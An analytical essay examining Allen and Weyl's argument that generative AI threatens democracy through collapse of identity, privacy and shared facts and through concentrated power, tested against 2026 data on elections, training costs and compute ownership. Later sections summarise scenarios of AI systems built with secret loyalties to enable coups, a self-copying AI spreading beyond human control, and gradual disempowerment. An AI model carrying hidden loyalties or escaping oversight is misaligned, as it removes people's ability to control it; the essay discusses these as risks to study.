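# Allen and Weyl's "The Real Dangers of Generative AI": concentrated power and democratic control

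## The essay and the two dangers it describes

Generative artificial intelligence is software that produces text, images, sound or video on request. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most advanced program of this kind, and technologists and policymakers warned of what such programs could do to democratic government. In *The Real Dangers of Generative AI*, published in the January 2024 issue of the Journal of Democracy, Danielle Allen and E. Glen Weyl argue that the technology poses two opposite threats: it can break the systems that self-government depends on, and it can concentrate power in a few hands. Allen is a political theorist at Harvard University and directs its Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation. Weyl is an economist who leads research at Microsoft Research Special Projects and chairs the Plurality Institute. Microsoft is also a major investor in OpenAI, the essay's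 chief example.

Allen and Weyl call programs such as GPT-4 generative foundation models (GFMs), meaning large models with many uses that produce language, images or other media. They leave open whether GPT-4 is a step toward artificial general intelligence, a machine that could match people across most kinds of work. Their argument relies only on two abilities that they consider already evident. GFMs can deceive and watch people on a large scale, and they give citizens, organizations and states new ways to communicate, plan and decide.

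### From one intelligence to concentrated power

Part of the argument is older than GPT-4. Allen and Weyl wrote *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021), a Harvard discussion paper on the aims of the leading laboratories, with five co-authors. The paper criticized "actually existing AI", its term for the vision that guided OpenAI, DeepMind and Facebook's AI researchers, not for any particular technique. The paper found three commitments in that vision. Developers measured progress by competition with human ability, and they wanted machines that worked without human input. These two led to the third, centralization, because capital and decisions ended up with a small group of engineers, whether or not anyone had intended this.

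The argument from intelligence to power starts with the assumption that intelligence is one thing, which people have and a machine could have too. A laboratory that wants credit for building it will put as many resources as possible inside the machine and let as few people as possible help from outside, because outside help makes the machine look less intelligent. Money then flows to very large systems with very small teams. Siddarth and colleagues pointed to the $1 billion that Microsoft invested through OpenAI in developing GPT-3, an earlier language model, with a staff of about 150. By their reckoning, the ratio of capital to staff was roughly that of Gosplan, the Soviet planning agency, in 1975. The 2024 essay turns the same thought into a play on words, in which technology that aims at a "singularity", a machine equal or superior to a supposed single human intelligence, leads to a second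 singularity of economic and political power.

One could object that capitalism, not a theory of intelligence, explains where the money goes. Siddarth and colleagues replied that companies often maximize clicks and engagement, which are poor proxies even for profit, so the habit of reducing complex matters to one number does harm of its own. This reply fits social media better than large models, because a company that believed in many kinds of intelligence would still need a great deal of money to train a competitive model. The objection has less force against the 2024 essay, because its abstract cites the scale of investment and the race between developers as causes, neither of which depends on what intelligence is.

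### Plurality

The alternative that Allen and Weyl propose is "plurality", an approach to technology with three premises:

- **Cognition.** Intelligence, human or machine, takes many forms that nobody can reduce to one, and people use it best when they draw on the whole variety.
- **Society.** Societies flourish when they are able to turn their diversity into cognitive, cultural and economic strength.
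- **Technology.** Tools that developers design with this variety in mind, so as to make the most of human diversity, offer the best chance of human flourishing.

The 2021 paper had offered some evidence for the premise about cognition. Research on cultural evolution found that anatomically modern humans improved their stone tools very slowly where they had no institutions for shared communication and memory. This supports the view that much of what people call intelligence belongs to groups. It does not settle whether one machine could acquire a broad range of abilities. But the political argument can hold even if one does, because such a system would give its owners more power.

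The most difficult part of the premise on society is its condition that the tools help different groups work together. Allen told Gultasli, in *Prof. Allen*, an interview for the European Center for Populism Studies, that plurality can feed tribalism and conflict or creativity and innovation, depending on how people activate it. Diversity alone therefore guarantees neither outcome, and the premises leave open the practical question of whether the tools can help groups cooperate.

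### Collapse, step by step

Allen and Weyl use "collapse" to mean the failure of the identity systems, privacy and shared facts that democracy needs, which results in chaos. The other danger, "singularity", is that a single will directs social life. That will could belong to a technical elite, a few companies, an autocratic state or a machine.

Allen and Weyl begin their account of collapse with what an ordinary election needs. The state must count its population accurately, register eligible voters and accept votes only from them. Voters must be able to understand the choices and form views with some basis in fact, and people who agree with one another must be able to talk with little outside surveillance. Legal rights alone do not secure these conditions. Free speech would not create a marketplace of ideas if noise drowned out every speaker, and the right to vote would not make an election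 sound if someone could secretly produce endless copies of people and their records. Democracy depends on technologies that make rights usable, and another technology can undermine them. Authoritarian governments already often flood information systems on purpose instead of relying on censorship alone.

Allen and Weyl draw on *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (Jain, Hitzig and Mishkin, 2023) to explain why generative AI threatens identity, privacy and shared facts together. The context of a message is who sends it, why, where, when and how, as distinct from its content. People have contextual confidence when they can identify the authentic context of an exchange and protect what they say from reuse or recombination outside the context they intended. People talking in the same room get much of this confidence without effort, but a familiar voice on the telephone may be an imitation,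 and anyone can forward an email to a stranger.

Contextual confidence builds on "contextual integrity", Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. Under this theory, a flow of information is private if it respects the norms of the setting where it began. For example, a doctor may share what a patient says with a specialist, but not with the patient's employer. Contextual integrity is a test for a single act of communication, while contextual confidence describes the whole environment. Where contextual confidence is high, violations of contextual integrity are rare. The two halves of contextual confidence depend on each other, because people who cannot tell who is listening cannot agree on what the listener may repeat.

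The essay uses **authentication** to mean checking that people are who they say they are, and that they are citizens. Such checks usually combine something a person is (a fingerprint or another body measurement), something they know (a secret), and something they have (a document or a key). Allen and Weyl expect generative models to do little damage to biometrics taken from the individual, or to physical keys that resist copying. Documents such as driver's licenses and passports are more vulnerable wherever an electronic copy is accepted in place of the original. Imitations of faces and voices are also becoming cheaper and more convincing. Authorities may respond by relying more on secrets, but models are getting better at working these out from public information. A skilled detective can already work out the name of someone's primary school, and models could give every fraudster that ability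 for very little money.

The division into three factors leaves out a distinction that may matter more, between checks made in person and checks made at a distance. In-person checks hold up much better, whichever factor they use. A face or a voice is part of a person, but a video link transmits it as data, which software can generate. Jain and colleagues give the example of a hurried call from a relative in trouble, with an AI-generated voice and a false caller ID.

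**Privacy** has depended more on a shortage of skilled snoopers than on law or locks. An expert in body language or an intelligence analyst could discover most of what people regard as private, but few people have such skills and most cannot afford to hire someone who does. Generative models make this kind of snooping cheaper. Jain and colleagues add that a model may repeat sensitive details from its training data, or combine scattered facts to identify a person and guess the rest. For Allen and Weyl, the political harm extends beyond individuals to groups, because civil society organizations need to plan out of sight of the governments they oppose and cheap surveillance exposes those plans.

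Allen and Weyl consider the loss of shared understanding the most harmful. Citizens who want to act together need some common ground in facts, values and ways of analyzing a problem. Allen and Weyl illustrate this with Neal Stephenson's 1995 novel *The Diamond Age*, in which the lower classes receive entertaining digital content that makes collective action impossible, while the ruling elite all read the same printed newspaper and so can coordinate. As models adapt content to each reader, people may come to rely on information that others don't see, a danger Allen and Weyl compare to that of censorship.

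This goes further than the concept Allen and Weyl borrow from Jain and colleagues, who hold that communication depends on truthfulness, meaning that people say only what they believe to be true, and not on agreement about what is true. An honest news report can turn out to be wrong the next day without harming this norm. In their view, a public can live with a good deal of factual disagreement if people know who is speaking and why. They also note that earlier media removed context, which people then slowly restored. Scribes' clients rolled seals into wet clay, and printers added the publisher and date to their books. Broadcasters added more disclaimers after Orson Welles's radio play about a Martian invasion frightened some listeners, although newspapers competing with radio had exaggerated the panic.

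### Evidence from recent elections

More than a hundred countries held elections in 2024, and experts predicted months of "AI elections". Some of what they expected happened. *Os reais perigos da IA para a democracia* (2025), the Portuguese version of a later Journal of Democracy essay, mentions chatbots that imitated politicians, cartoon avatars that campaigns used to improve a candidate's image, and non-consensual intimate images of women running for office. The chatbots are clearly impersonation, but the avatars are closer to ordinary advertising, so not every political use of AI should be counted as deception.

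The same caution applies to spending. Campaigns in the US midterms of November 2026 spent over 3,000 times as much on promoting AI-generated advertisements as in the 2024 cycle, according to Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. The 2024 total must then have been about $62,000 at most, so the multiple is high largely because spending started near zero. The $187 million is still a large sum, but it measures how much campaigns paid to show the advertisements, not how many viewers believed them.

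There is better evidence that authentication can fail. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an Iranian operation that OpenAI reported stopping in October 2026. According to OpenAI, the operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets. Legitimate outlets published some of the copy. Their editors had misjudged who they were dealing with, the kind of error that Jain and colleagues describe. Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center for Justice also tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. The chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories. But most could not recognize AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves, so a voter who asks a chatbot whether a clip is real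 will often get no useful help.

Other measurements from 2026 suggest a milder problem than collapse. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which only 8% of US adults said they had used a chatbot for information about that year's election. Jonathan Nagler of New York University found that people who asked chatbots political questions mostly wanted facts, and much less often asked for judgments such as whom to vote for. When Kevin Greene of Princeton University checked answers about eligibility and the time, place and manner of voting, most were accurate about 92 to 95% of the time, with lower accuracy in Spanish. One wrong answer in every twelve to twenty is too many for someone looking for a polling place. But so few people ask that chatbots are unlikely to have misled much of the electorate about how to vote, although the survey may miss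 people who read the AI summaries in Google's search results.

None of these figures measures how many votes a fake video changed, so they cannot rule out a larger effect from deepfakes. But they are evidence against the strong version of the claim, that the systems for running elections stop working. The researchers whom Bode and Groome report on described election officials who lacked money, expertise and contact with AI companies, but did not describe a breakdown in registration or counting. The officials worried mainly about inaccurate AI-generated content and the loss of public trust.

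The damage to trust may be the hardest to see. Experts quoted by Walker (2026) in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* feared that voters would doubt real material as well as believe false material. Allen expects something similar, and told Gultasli that people will rely on those they actually know, because they already recognize personalized feeds as unreliable. This would protect them from some deception, but it would also make it harder to share a trusted message at scale. Civil society groups that need to reach strangers would then have more difficulty doing so, even in a country that still held its elections on schedule.

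## How generative AI is said to concentrate power

Allen and Weyl's second danger is concentrated power. Frontier models, the most capable of their time, cost so much to train that few organizations can afford to build them. These organizations employ small teams of similar people, whose design choices affect everyone who uses the models. The engineers need few others to carry out their decisions, while even an autocrat has to work through a bureaucracy. They aim to replace human labor, which would move income from workers to owners of capital. And because so few organizations build the models, an authoritarian would have to capture only a few chokepoints to control them. Allen and Weyl believed that parts of this were already taking shape in 2023, and they gave figures that later data can test.

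### The cost of training

Allen and Weyl report that a single training run for GPT-4 cost at least $100 million. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimated that the cost of the largest runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and projected that it would pass $1 billion by 2027. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, charts later estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry. By these estimates, the most expensive run as of July 2026 cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4, or hundreds of millions of dollars. The cost had therefore roughly doubled each year, somewhat slower growth than the 2024 projection assumed.

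The final training run is only a small part of the cost of developing a model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024. Only about $500 million of this paid for the final runs of released models. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and other research. Spending has risen steeply since then. Anthropic, a major rival of OpenAI, spent $433 million on computing power and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. This covers serving customers, not just training a model, but few organizations could afford it.

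High costs limit who can lead more than they limit who can build a useful model, because following the leaders costs much less. Denain and Wu found that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent $141 million and $216 million on research computing over periods of about a year, roughly one thirty-fifth and one twenty-third of what OpenAI spent. A follower can learn from published work which ideas succeed, or train on the output of a leading model. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models for this purpose. With only three companies to compare, Denain and Wu could not establish how much followers save by learning from the leaders.

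### Small teams and the Manhattan Project

To show how few people were involved, Allen and Weyl compare OpenAI, with its few hundred employees, to the Manhattan Project, the US program that built the first atomic bombs. They say the project had a similar budget after adjusting for inflation, but over a thousand times the staff and at least a hundred times as many core scientists and engineers.

The staff figure is too high on any like-for-like comparison. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, used a once-secret personnel report to show that employment peaked at 125,310 in 1944. OpenAI had 375 employees in February 2023 and 770 late that year, according to Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*. The project's peak workforce was about 160 to 330 times the size of OpenAI's. The ratio exceeds a thousand only if one compares everyone the project ever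 hired, about 610,000 people by the end of 1946, with OpenAI's staff in a single month.

The budgets of OpenAI and the Manhattan Project were less similar than Allen and Weyl suggest. OpenAI had raised $11 billion by late 2023, a little over a third of the Manhattan Project's cost in 2012 dollars, and less after adjusting for later inflation. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president testified the company would spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026. That is about what the Manhattan Project cost in today's money. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 employees to about 8,000.

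| | Manhattan Project | OpenAI, 2023 | OpenAI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | About $2 billion in total ($30 billion in 2012 dollars) | $11 billion raised to date | $50 billion for computing power in one year |
| Staff | 125,310 at peak | 375 to 770 | 4,500, with plans for 8,000 |
| Peak project staff divided by OpenAI staff | | 163 to 334 | 16 to 28 |

The point about capital and people still holds after these corrections. In late 2023 OpenAI had raised roughly 45 times as much money per employee, adjusted for inflation, as the Manhattan Project spent per worker at its peak. But part of the gap exists because the Manhattan Project did more of its work in-house. The plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford took 84% of the project's money, according to cost figures from Brookings, and most of its workers built or operated them. Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs, had a couple of thousand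 people at most. OpenAI rents its data centers and buys its chips, so the people who build them are not on its payroll.

A project can also employ many people without sharing power among them. Some of the Manhattan Project's construction workers did not know that they were working on atomic energy, and they had no say in how the government used the bomb. The project's leaders needed their workers' labor but not their approval, and many workers quit. Construction at Hanford lost an average of 20% of its workers each month, with three resignations for every dismissal. At Oak Ridge, a contractor held a rally to persuade people to stay.

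Allen and Weyl also contrast the Manhattan Project's single, temporary purpose with OpenAI's plan to sell its technology across most of the economy for a long time. They write that the government dismantled the project once it had the weapons, but staff numbers fell after the war and then started to recover in late 1946, before the new Atomic Energy Commission took over the work. The breadth of OpenAI's plan is still a real difference, since it gives the company influence over many activities at once.

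### Decisions that need few people

A model's developers decide how it behaves, for example which requests it refuses. Allen and Weyl point out that the teams behind three leading language models, GPT, Bloom and Claude, took different approaches to alignment, the shaping of a model's behavior. These differences support their claim that design choices matter, but fit less well with their description of the decision-makers as one small, homogeneous group, often white, secular American men with a narrow technical training. They give no staffing data for that description, and rival developers with similar backgrounds evidently made different choices. OpenAI's later growth does not resolve the concern about a small group, because a company can hire thousands of people without giving more of them a say in these choices.

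"The Real Dangers of Generative AI" argues that AI engineers can put their decisions into effect more directly than a head of state can. A head of state has wider formal powers but needs layers of officials to use them, and those officials can delay an order, misunderstand it or refuse it. When a developer changes a model's default behavior, the change reaches users without passing through anyone else.

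Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply a similar idea to governments in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organization Forethought. People who seize power have so far needed soldiers to obey them and officials to keep the state running. AI systems that could do these jobs would remove the need for human cooperation, and with it a check that works even when laws fail. Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways this could happen:

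- Political or military leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
- People who run an AI project could build secret loyalties into systems that the state later uses.
- A small group could keep for itself AI with superhuman abilities in fields such as hacking, weapons development and strategy.

Under these conditions, the bureaucracy that Allen and Weyl see as a limit on autocrats would no longer limit them. The two accounts need different evidence, though. Allen and Weyl describe companies that already exist and can gain power without anyone planning it. A coup requires someone who intends to carry it out and AI that can replace much of an army or civil service. Safeguards, such as the audits for hidden loyalties that Davidson and his co-authors recommend, would also have to fail.

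### From labor to capital

Allen and Weyl see concentration throughout the technology-driven economy, not only in AI companies. Labor's share of national income has fallen by about 10 percent in most advanced economies since its peak in the 1970s. They link this decline to technologies that replace workers instead of complementing them, and to the growing market power of large companies. OpenAI's stated goal is to build systems that do most economically valuable work better than people. Allen and Weyl argue that such systems are almost perfectly suited to reducing labor's share further.

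Labor's share of income began falling decades before generative AI existed, so that fall cannot show that generative AI moves income to capital. It can serve as a precedent, but how strong a one depends on its cause. If automation drove the fall, more automation may well continue it. If market power did, the lesson is mainly about competition, because a dominant company can hold down wages or raise prices without automating anything. Economists could test the claim about generative AI directly by checking whether labor's share fell faster than its earlier trend in the industries that adopted the models most.

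Revenue in the AI industry offers some evidence but cannot replace that test. In May 2026 Epoch AI put annual revenue per employee at roughly $14 million for Anthropic and $6.5 million for OpenAI, more than at any other technology company in the Forbes Global 2000, a ranking of the world's largest public companies. Much of this money goes to suppliers of computing power, which have their own employees, so a high figure for one company does not show how the whole industry divides its income between labor and capital.

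In *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy* (the English original of *Os reais perigos da IA para a democracia*), Jackson and Woolley (2025) explain how a shift of income to capital could also shift political power. They argue that democracy can exist under capitalism because the owners of capital need an educated workforce, and so tolerate its demands for redistribution. Trade unions and workers' bargaining power strengthen this arrangement. Owners who believe that AI can replace these workers have less reason to tolerate their demands. Since the argument depends on what owners believe, the political effect could start before AI can replace many people.

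Jackson and Woolley also expect a less visible outcome than rule by a single will. Very rich people may prefer to keep the forms of democracy, because a strong autocrat would threaten their own independence. Elections would continue while the public lost influence over policy, and the resulting inequality would weaken democracy further. Jackson and Woolley fear that, in the worst case, only an economic collapse or civil conflict would break this cycle. They cite research finding that inequality strongly predicts democratic decline, even in older democracies. Their evidence for AI's contribution is more speculative. For its effect on jobs, they rely partly on a forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could replace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years.

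### Chokepoints

Allen and Weyl accept that people may disagree about how dangerous technical and economic concentration is, but they think every supporter of democracy should fear chokepoints, because an authoritarian could seize them. Their main worry here is that as language models become consumer products, whoever controls the models gains an exceptional opportunity to control what people learn. Jackson and Woolley share this worry. The opportunity was still limited in the 2026 US elections, when few adults turned to chatbots for information about the vote.

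Computing power is a more obvious chokepoint. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their computing power from these and other cloud companies. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay xAI, a competitor, up to $15 billion a year for all of one data center and part of another.

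The five best-resourced AI developers probably used less than half of the world's computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20%. But these two have been growing faster than the rest. If they started with 20% and grew their computing power fourfold a year while the world's tripled, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Epoch AI offers this as an illustration and doubts that the industry can sustain such growth without an economic transformation.

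The five owners compete with one another, so no single owner controls their combined share. But all five are US companies, and one government could give orders to them all. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, which leaves little capacity in China for anyone who wanted an alternative. A democratic government could use the same chokepoints for legitimate regulation, so how dangerous they are depends heavily on who governs and under what legal limits.

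### How quickly others catch up

If others can soon match the leaders, high training costs create only a temporary advantage. The best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are some months behind the best closed models. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that in October 2026 the strongest open-weight model for cyber tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI also estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, 0.04 cents.

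This is strong evidence that a few companies cannot keep a particular ability to themselves for long, but weaker evidence that power is spreading, because power also depends on being first and on scale. In hacking, a six-month lead may be enough to find and exploit flaws before defenders fix them. Scale depends on chips, which downloading a free model does not provide. Epoch AI calculates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents based on frontier models at the same time. The owners of that hardware will have far more AI labor than someone who runs a free model on a few machines. Revenue has also spread more slowly than ability. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

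Developers can also withhold their strongest models from the public. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, to selected organizations that would use it to secure their software (Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, June 2026). In June the company released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. In November Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026).

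Developers have good reasons to withhold a model that could help criminals, but withholding it leaves a private company to choose who may use the most capable tools. Outsiders who compare public models will also underestimate the leaders' advantage. The exclusive access that Davidson and his co-authors fear would be much longer and more secret than the Mythos restriction, which Anthropic announced. Still, falling prices for older abilities offer little protection if developers stop selling the newest ones.

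### What experts expect

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 AI experts from 37 countries to assess 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Of the experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which took place between September and November 2025. For each risk within their expertise, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that governments and organizations added no new safeguards, and once assuming that they made practical, cost-effective efforts.

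The experts rated the severity of power centralization without new safeguards at 3.47 out of 5 on average, the fourth highest of the 24 risks and only 0.02 below the top three. They gave it an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm (95% confidence interval 12.1 to 24.8%), which fell to 11% with practical safeguards. When all participants chose their three greatest concerns, 23.5% included power centralization, second only to weapons and cyberattacks. False information, which belongs to Allen and Weyl's first danger, scored almost as high for severity at 3.44. These ratings give some support for taking both dangers seriously, and little reason to treat one as much worse than the other.

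The 18% covers more than the risk of an AI-enabled dictatorship. The category combined concentrated power with an unfair distribution of benefits, and "catastrophic" outcomes included both a financial loss above $100 billion and a global collapse of democracy. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Participants disagreed especially strongly about risks without historical precedents, including this one. One called it "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", arguing that the organizations developing AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits.

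## Why the essay rejects both rapid release and centralised control

Allen and Weyl argue that the simplest remedies cannot reduce both dangers, because each one reduces one danger by adding to the other.

### The trade-off

The simplest way to prevent collapse is to put new technology under central control or to slow its development until institutions adapt. Allen and Weyl object that this concentrates power, if only by giving authoritarian states the technical lead. Releasing open-source models quickly and for free is the simplest way to prevent that concentration, since no company or government would control them. But it would also give fraudsters and propagandists the same tools before institutions have defenses against them.

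Allen and Weyl think autocracies have an easier task because they need to avoid only chaos. Chaos would disrupt the surveillance and identity systems they rule through, while a further concentration of power would not change their nature. China's rules fit this description. In *A Roadmap for Governing AI*, a Harvard paper on regulation, Allen, Hubbard and colleagues (2024) report that China requires conspicuous labels on synthetic content and bars generative AI services from producing material that subverts state power or undermines social stability. Still, "only chaos" is a little too strong, because a ruler also has good reason to fear concentrated power held by someone else, such as a general or a company with better AI than the state has.

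Democracies have sometimes survived wars and pandemics by temporarily concentrating power. Allen and Weyl think this would be a poor model for AI, which develops very fast, affects most of society and poses risks over an uncertain period. A government that took control of AI development could not say when it would give that control back, unlike a wartime government, which can promise to return its emergency powers when the war ends.

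Allen and Weyl argue against remedies rather than named opponents. They do not debate accelerationists, who want companies to develop and release AI as fast as possible with few restrictions, or researchers who study existential risk, the risk of an event that would destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Both groups have answers to the argument, but these come from works that do not discuss the essay.

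### Retreat, containment and mobilization

Allen and Weyl divide the possible defenses into three strategies. One of these, **retreat**, means relying less on digital communication to find out what is true, and more on meeting in person. They object that it leaves digital life open to authoritarian governments that want to extend their control. This is a good argument against retreat as a general policy, because a national electorate cannot all meet in person, but it is much weaker against retreat in particular places. For example, an election office that asks voters to show their documents at a desk makes impersonation harder without helping authoritarian governments.

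**Containment** means detecting, labeling and limiting what generative models produce, usually with watermarks, signals in the content that software can recognize. It would stop malicious users only if nearly every country adopted the same measures. Allen and Weyl also object that containment usually depends on defensive regulation, which tends to leave the technology with a few companies that are not accountable to voters.

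Allen and Weyl do not explain how a watermark could have such a large effect, but one possible way involves open-weight models. Someone who runs a model on their own computer can often remove the watermarking software. Determined fraudsters could therefore evade a watermarking law that honest users followed, unless the government also restricted open-weight models. If it did, the public would have to depend on the remaining companies. Marking genuine material avoids much of this problem, because people who want to be believed have a reason to keep the mark.

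Allen and Weyl argue that laws and incentives favoring open-source models could hasten collapse and also deprive developers in democracies of the capacity to match the models of authoritarian states. The second objection assumes that democracies have the most to lose from openness. By 2026, however, the strongest open-weight models came from China, so democracies were also gaining technology from open release.

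**Mobilization**, the strategy Allen and Weyl prefer, means using generative models and cryptography to strengthen democratic institutions and create new ways for the public to take part in decisions. The trade-off alone cannot show that it would work. It also needs governments willing to invest, and Allen and Weyl recall that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried and failed to get public support for the company before turning to private money. They claim only that the other strategies, retreat and containment, cannot protect plural societies by themselves. A government could still combine either one with mobilization.

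### When the ruler is a machine

Allen and Weyl treat rule by a machine that can copy itself and spread outside human control as a form of singularity, equivalent to rule by a small, uniform elite.

This claim is right about democracy, because citizens could not vote out either a human elite or a machine, but it is wrong about survival. Members of an elite need food, air and a livable climate, so they have some reason to keep the planet habitable, however badly they treat everyone else. A machine may need none of these things. Human rulers also grow old, quarrel and lose the loyalty of their followers, and many societies have recovered from tyranny, but none could recover from extinction.

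Advanced AI could narrow the difference in reversibility. Davidson and his co-authors fear a dictatorship that needs no soldiers or officials. Such a dictatorship might outlast its founders. If it were permanent and worldwide, it would count as an existential catastrophe under the usual definition, even if everyone survived.

Controlling a company also takes different measures from controlling an AI system. A legislature can break up a company, replace its directors or put it under public ownership, but the public could still lose control of the AI systems the company built, because none of these steps makes a system do what its developers intend.

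Weyl has since given a reason to think that the two problems share a cause. In a November 2025 talk, reported in the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, Weyl argued that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years, because corporations, democracies and religions can all do things that no individual can. Weyl urged engineers to build AI as an extension of these human relationships. In Weyl's view, a system that developers separate from people is dangerous because it lacks the feedback that would keep it stable, and not useful because it plays no part in production. Weyl's example of the alternative was Kaizen, a Japanese approach to manufacturing after the Second World War. Factory workers who received carefully chosen information about the whole process could better improve their own part of it.

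If Weyl is right, involving more people makes AI safer as well as more democratic. But corporations, democracies and religions are all made up of people and stop working without them. We can therefore learn little from them about a system that could work without people, which is the kind that worries existential risk researchers.

Those researchers can reply that they already count concentrated power as a danger. Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside included it in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, an essay that the Journal of Democracy offers alongside Allen and Weyl's, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio warns that nobody can guarantee control over AI with superhuman abilities. He calls for action to protect democracy and human rights as well as human existence.

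Loss of control also doesn't require one unified intelligence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how companies and states could replace people with many separate AI systems for ordinary competitive reasons. As institutions came to need human workers, soldiers and taxpayers less, they would have less reason to serve people. This argument is close to Jackson and Woolley's about owners who no longer need workers, but it extends to the whole of society. People could therefore lose control even if Allen and Weyl are entirely right that intelligence takes many forms.

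### Allen's support for a pause and for licensing

Less than a year before the essay appeared, Allen signed the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The Boston broadcaster GBH (2023) reported that Allen wanted governments to hold a global convention and establish a pause. In a Washington Post column, *The next level of AI is approaching. Our democracy isn't ready*, Allen wrote that a pause could give democracy time to govern the technology and to experiment with using it to improve government. Allen also asked for public investment in outside audits, faster work on technical standards, and rules for the computing power behind new models.

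The letter and the essay are compatible if the pause is used to prepare for mobilization. A six-month pause is also far from the open-ended emergency that Allen and Weyl fear. Their objection about autocracies would still apply if only democratic countries paused, though a global convention could in principle avoid this. The letter's proposal is also a counterexample to the claim that slowing AI concentrates power, because a ceiling at the level of GPT-4 would have held back OpenAI, the leader, while its rivals caught up. The major laboratories did not pause, so nobody knows how well this would have worked.

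*A Roadmap for Governing AI*, which Allen wrote with five colleagues but without Weyl, came out in the same month as the essay. It addresses the dispute between people who worry about present harms, such as biased software, and people who worry about existential risk, and calls it a false dichotomy. It argues that governments face a problem of organization, which they can solve by giving each task to a suitable body. Existing agencies would handle present harms, and a new agency or coordinating task force would watch for dangerous new abilities. Allen and her colleagues are still more skeptical of the second camp, and describe predictions of extreme risk as taking cues from science fiction and giving priority to distant and unlikely catastrophes.

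Dividing the work this way settles who studies which problem, but somebody would still have to decide what to do when a measure helps with one problem and makes another worse. An agency responsible for competition might welcome a powerful open-weight model, while the agency watching for dangerous abilities might want to block it. The same choice makes the essay's trade-off difficult.

The Roadmap also makes proposals that are hard to reconcile with the essay's case against containment, because they would concentrate control. Allen and colleagues want the new body to license laboratories whose research is likely to produce new abilities, and to set conditions that a model must meet before release. They also propose a global accord against unregulated open-source release and an international agency modeled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities.

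Taken together, the essay and *A Roadmap for Governing AI*, by Allen and colleagues, object to control without accountability, not to control as such. The essay's abstract supports this reading, since it describes the danger as "concentrations of democratically unaccountable power (both public and private)". Allen and colleagues argue that moving authority from companies to public agencies succeeds only if the agencies answer to a self-governing public. They recommend publicly owned computing power, stronger use of antitrust law and electoral reform, and suggest trying citizens' assemblies in the governance of AI companies. The journal version of the Roadmap (2025) makes 17 recommendations, including large investments in democracy itself.

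### The case for rapid release

Accelerationists deny that releasing models quickly has to cause collapse. The investor Marc Andreessen argued in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that governments should not obstruct open-source AI. To counter fake people and videos, he proposed building systems that let people verify themselves and genuine content with cryptographic signatures. This is very close to mobilization. The disagreement is largely about timing, because Andreessen expected defenders to keep up, while Allen and Weyl fear the damage will come before the defenses.

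The Trump administration took a similar position in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which encouraged open-source and open-weight models and proposed specific measures against deepfakes in court evidence. Some advocates of openness go further. Allen and colleagues note that signatories of a 2023 statement released by Mozilla argued that openness makes AI safer.

The evidence so far favors the accelerationists on this point, though not decisively. Capable open-weight models were widely available by the 2026 US midterms, and researchers did not describe anything like collapse in those elections. But developers had held back some of their strongest models, so the midterms did not test unrestricted release.

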